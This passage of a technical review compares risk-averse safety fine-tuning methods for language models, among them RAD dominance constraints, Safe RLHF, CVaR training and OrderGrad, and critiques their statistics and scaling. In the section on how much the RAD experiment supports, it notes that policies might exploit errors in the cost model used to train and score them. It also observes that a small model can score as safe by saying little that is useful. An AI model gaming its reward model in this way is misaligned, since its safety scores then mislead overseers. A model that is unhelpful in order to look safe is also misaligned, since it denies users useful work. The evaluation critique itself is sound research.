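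The cost model and GPT-4o-mini also gave conflicting results about which version is safest. The VaR version had the lowest share of safe responses according to the cost model but the highest share of wins over the baseline according to GPT-4o-mini. The two evaluations used different prompts, so both results could be right, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on the cost model's ranking of the seven versions.

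Like the mean win rates on leaderboards, these figures do not measure how harmful the losing response is. They therefore provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, which are the main reason to prefer a dominance constraint to a limit on the mean.

### What the "dominance difference" measures

Chittepu and colleagues compare whole cost distributions using a dominance difference, which is one model's favourable gap over another minus its unfavourable gap. With equal weights, this is the difference in mean cost, and with other weights, it is the difference in the corresponding risk measure. The name is misleading because a model can have a positive dominance difference over another without dominating it. With equal weights, policies A and B both have a dominance difference of 0.6 over the example baseline, but only A dominates it.

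The next table compares each RAD version with Safe RLHF. Positive numbers favour RAD.

| RAD weighting | Unweighted difference (mean cost) | Difference under the version's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 |
| 0.9 quantile (VaR) | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
| CVaR of worst tenth | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 |
| Linear | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Wang | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 |
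| Power | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 |
| Exponential | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 |

With only three runs, an average must be about 2.5 standard deviations from zero to pass a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. Only the CVaR version passes, and it passes in both columns. Its mean cost is higher than Safe RLHF's, but its cost in the worst tenth is lower.

The CVaR version of RAD lowered the average of the worst tenth by 139.83 relative to the baseline. That was 56.61 more than Safe RLHF, which must therefore have lowered it by about 83. RAD's reduction in the tail was about 1.7 times as large as Safe RLHF's, but its reduction in the mean was 8 percent smaller. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that weighting the tail changes what a model learns. It also means that, on these estimates, neither model dominates the other in first or second order.

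A positive unweighted difference does not establish dominance, although a negative one rules it out. Chittepu and colleagues do not report the two gaps separately, so their results do not show whether any RAD model dominates Safe RLHF or even the baseline, which the constraint was meant to make it dominate. Reporting the unfavourable gap for each pair would have answered the question. About 45 percent of the baseline's responses had a cost above zero, compared with between 3 and 12 percent of RAD's, but this shows an advantage at only one cost level, and dominance requires one at every level.

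### The scale of the numbers and the Wang result

The reported differences are hard to interpret as amounts of cost. The baseline's mean cost was about 0 and Safe RLHF's limit was −10, yet the reported difference between the two policies is 138.51. Chittepu and colleagues say they did not normalise the weights in this measure, so the values are probably a multiple of the true differences. If Safe RLHF ended close to its limit, the multiple is about 14, and the uniform version's advantage of 7.92 is a little over half a unit of cost. Ratios between unweighted differences do not depend on the multiple, and the uniform version's advantage over Safe RLHF is about 6 percent of Safe RLHF's improvement on the baseline.

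The lack of normalisation also explains most of the largest improvement in the results. Under its own weights, the Wang version improved on the baseline by 432.69, while the uniform, CVaR, linear, power and exponential versions improved by 134 to 147. The printed Wang weights average about 2.85 instead of 1, and correcting for this reduces the improvement to about 152, close to the others. The same correction reduces the Wang version's advantage over Safe RLHF from 27.91 to about 9.8, so it no longer looks better than the exponential version.

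The VaR version has the opposite anomaly, an improvement of only 17.59 over the baseline. A bell curve with a height of 1, centred at the 0.9 quantile with the stated width of 0.1, has an area of about 0.21. If Chittepu and colleagues used such a curve, dividing by its area would correct the improvement to about 83. A constant factor like this makes comparisons between weightings meaningless, although, as they say, it does not affect comparisons under one weighting.

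### How much the RAD experiment supports

The experiments used the same cost model to train the policies, count their safe responses and compute the dominance differences. A policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors would therefore score well on both measures. This problem can be large. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4 rated far more responses unsafe than their cost model did. HarmBench is the only independent check on RAD, and it shows a much less clear advantage over Safe RLHF than over the baseline.

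RAD and Safe RLHF use different training algorithms as well as different constraints. Chittepu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with the settings that Dai and colleagues published, which may not suit Qwen2.5-3B. A difference in results could therefore come from the algorithm or its settings rather than the constraint.

The uniform version helps separate these explanations, because it uses RAD's algorithm but puts no extra weight on the tail. When the unfavourable gap is small, its constraint is nearly the same as Safe RLHF's limit on the mean. The uniform version performed about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that the algorithm alone did not produce the CVaR version's better tail. If so, the benefit came from the weights, and a method that trains on the tail directly might achieve the same benefit without comparing distributions.

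### Training on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained models on CVaR directly. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts, and the program sorts the completions by score and updates the model on only the lowest-scoring ones. The program starts with the whole batch and gradually reduces the share to the chosen level, because a model trained only on its failures from the start might never learn what a good completion looks like.

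The experiments used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, on three tasks. One was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the other two were to continue online comments and passages of web text without toxicity. The table gives the average score on the worst prompts among 5,000 test prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
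| Comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation over three runs, but the gain on film reviews is not. In a single run on film reviews with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11. Fluency fell slightly, with GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rising from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews.

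Chaudhary and colleagues say that their method "dominates" ordinary RLHF, especially in the riskiest quantiles. They sort the prompts by how negative or toxic they are, then compare the average score of the completions at each quantile. A model can have a better average on every group of prompts and still give the worst single response, as policy B does on one group. The "tail" in the table is also made up of difficult prompts, not the worst responses. The scores also measure tone more than harm. In one sample, a review calls a film awful and then says that the acting "was fantastic and I loved".

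### One model for several tail shares

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues extended this approach so that one model can take the desired share of worst responses as an input, instead of needing a separate model for each share. During training, the program picks a share at random, and a small network predicts the score below which that share of responses to the prompt will fall. The policy is penalized for responses that score below this cutoff. Extra parameters, about 1 percent of the model, adjust the policy's behaviour to the chosen share.

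They trained Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2, on shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and tested it on the shares in between. On one of their three tasks, a public cost model with 7 billion parameters scored responses to prompts like those used for Safe RLHF. The results below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2, and are restated as costs, so lower is better.

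| Training | CVaR, worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| Earlier method, worst 10% | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| Earlier method, worst 90% | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |
| Earlier method, separate model for each tested share | −8.58 | −8.73 | −9.10 | −9.21 |
| One adjustable model | −8.54 | −8.71 | −9.08 | −9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate models, the result Liu and colleagues emphasise. They report comparable performance with Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also say that their model outperforms the best of the five models trained with the earlier method, but on this task the differences are at most 0.06, well within the variation between runs.

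In the second and third rows, the model trained on the worst tenth has a lower CVaR than the one trained on the worst 90 percent at all four shares, so focusing on the tail did not make its broader averages worse. Second-order dominance requires this pattern at every share, although here the CVaR is calculated for each prompt separately and then averaged. The same ordering holds on a toxicity task. On film reviews, the ordering depends on the share. The model trained on the worst tenth gives a 0.66 probability of positive sentiment in the worst 20 percent of responses, against 0.29 for the other, but 0.79 against 0.89 in the worst 80 percent. The standard deviations there are around 0.25, so the reversal may be chance.

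Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge safety. On the Safe RLHF prompts, it preferred the separately trained models to the adjustable one in 52 to 56 percent of comparisons, and it never preferred the untrained model to the adjustable one. This makes it less likely that the gains over the untrained model come only from exploiting the cost model. However, both the cost model and the judge score only safety. A model with 70 million parameters can become very safe by saying little that is useful, and these scores would not show that.

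Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users who can choose the share could pick a large one to make the model less cautious. They recommend restricting the choice to a tested range in medicine, law and emergency response.

### Training on sorted samples

Parmas and colleagues published OrderGrad in June 2026. It trains on any weighted average of sorted scores, such as CVaR. It assigns credit to a response by comparing small groups that contain it with small groups that do not.

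For example, suppose three responses have costs of 0, 2 and 9, and the aim is to lower the expected worst cost in a group of two. A response's penalty is the average worst cost of the groups that contain it minus the average for those that don't. Both groups with the costliest response have a worst cost of 9, and the remaining group has a worst cost of 2, so the penalty is 7. For each of the other responses, the groups that contain it have worst costs of 2 and 9, an average of 5.5, and the group without it has a worst cost of 9, so the penalty is −3.5. Training therefore makes the costliest response less likely and the other two more likely. If the cost of 9 were 90, the penalty would be 88, so greater severity always increases the costliest response's penalty. With RAD's minimum favourable gap, greater severity has no further effect beyond a certain cost.

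These signals average exactly to the slope of the chosen objective, whereas RAD's signal omits the density of the costs. But with small groups the objective only approximates CVaR, and larger groups make the estimates noisier.

Parmas and colleagues tested CVaR training on a simulated investment problem, not on making a language model safer. One asset in the simulation has high returns but loses more than half its value in an occasional disaster. Disasters occurred in 10 percent of training episodes and 35 percent of test episodes. The results below are from five training runs.

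| | Trained on the mean | Trained on the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Episodes with a profit | 64.7% | 99.5% |
| Episodes that lose more than a tenth of the money | 34.2% | 0% |
| Share invested in the risky asset | 70.2% | 16.0% |

Neither policy dominates the other, since one has the higher mean and the other has the better tail, but most people would still find the choice easy. The experiment made tail training easier in one respect, because each batch of 256 episodes contained about 26 disasters. If a disaster happened once in 10,000 episodes, 97 percent of batches would contain none, and tail training could learn nothing about disasters from those batches.

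The language model tests used mathematics problems. Parmas and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the average of the best two of four attempts. When given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved a share 9.2 percentage points higher than when trained with GRPO, a standard method that trains on the mean. The gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 2.2 points.

Another experiment more closely resembles the problem of combining helpfulness with a limit on harm. The aim was to solve problems correctly without very long answers. When GRPO penalised every answer for its length, its answers became short and poor. OrderGrad rewarded correctness in the best two of four answers and penalised length only in the longest two, which eliminated extremely long answers with little loss of accuracy. The experiment limited length rather than harm, but the result suggests that penalising only the worst outcomes may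 interfere less with the main goal than penalising all of them.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

None of these four papers compares dominance training with direct training on CVaR or on order statistics. Chittepu and colleagues compare RAD only with the baseline and Safe RLHF. Liu and colleagues compare their model with versions of the earlier CVaR method, with prompting and with mixtures of trained models. In their language-model experiments, Parmas and colleagues compare OrderGrad with GRPO and with training on the single best attempt.

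Their numbers cannot be compared either, because the models range from 70 million to 8 billion parameters and the cost scales differ. Chittepu and colleagues also pool costs over prompts, while Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR for each prompt. RAD aims to maximise helpfulness subject to a constraint on cost, whereas the two CVaR methods aim to improve the tail of a single score.

A fair test would give each method the same baseline, prompts, reward model, cost model and training algorithm. The natural methods to compare are RAD with CVaR weights and a direct limit on CVaR, since both aim to lower the average cost of the worst tenth of responses. They should differ most on prompts that can produce responses far more harmful than any from the baseline, because only the CVaR limit penalises further increases in harm there. To detect this difference, an evaluator would need to measure the unfavourable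 gap and the CVaR at several tail shares, using a judge that was not used in training.
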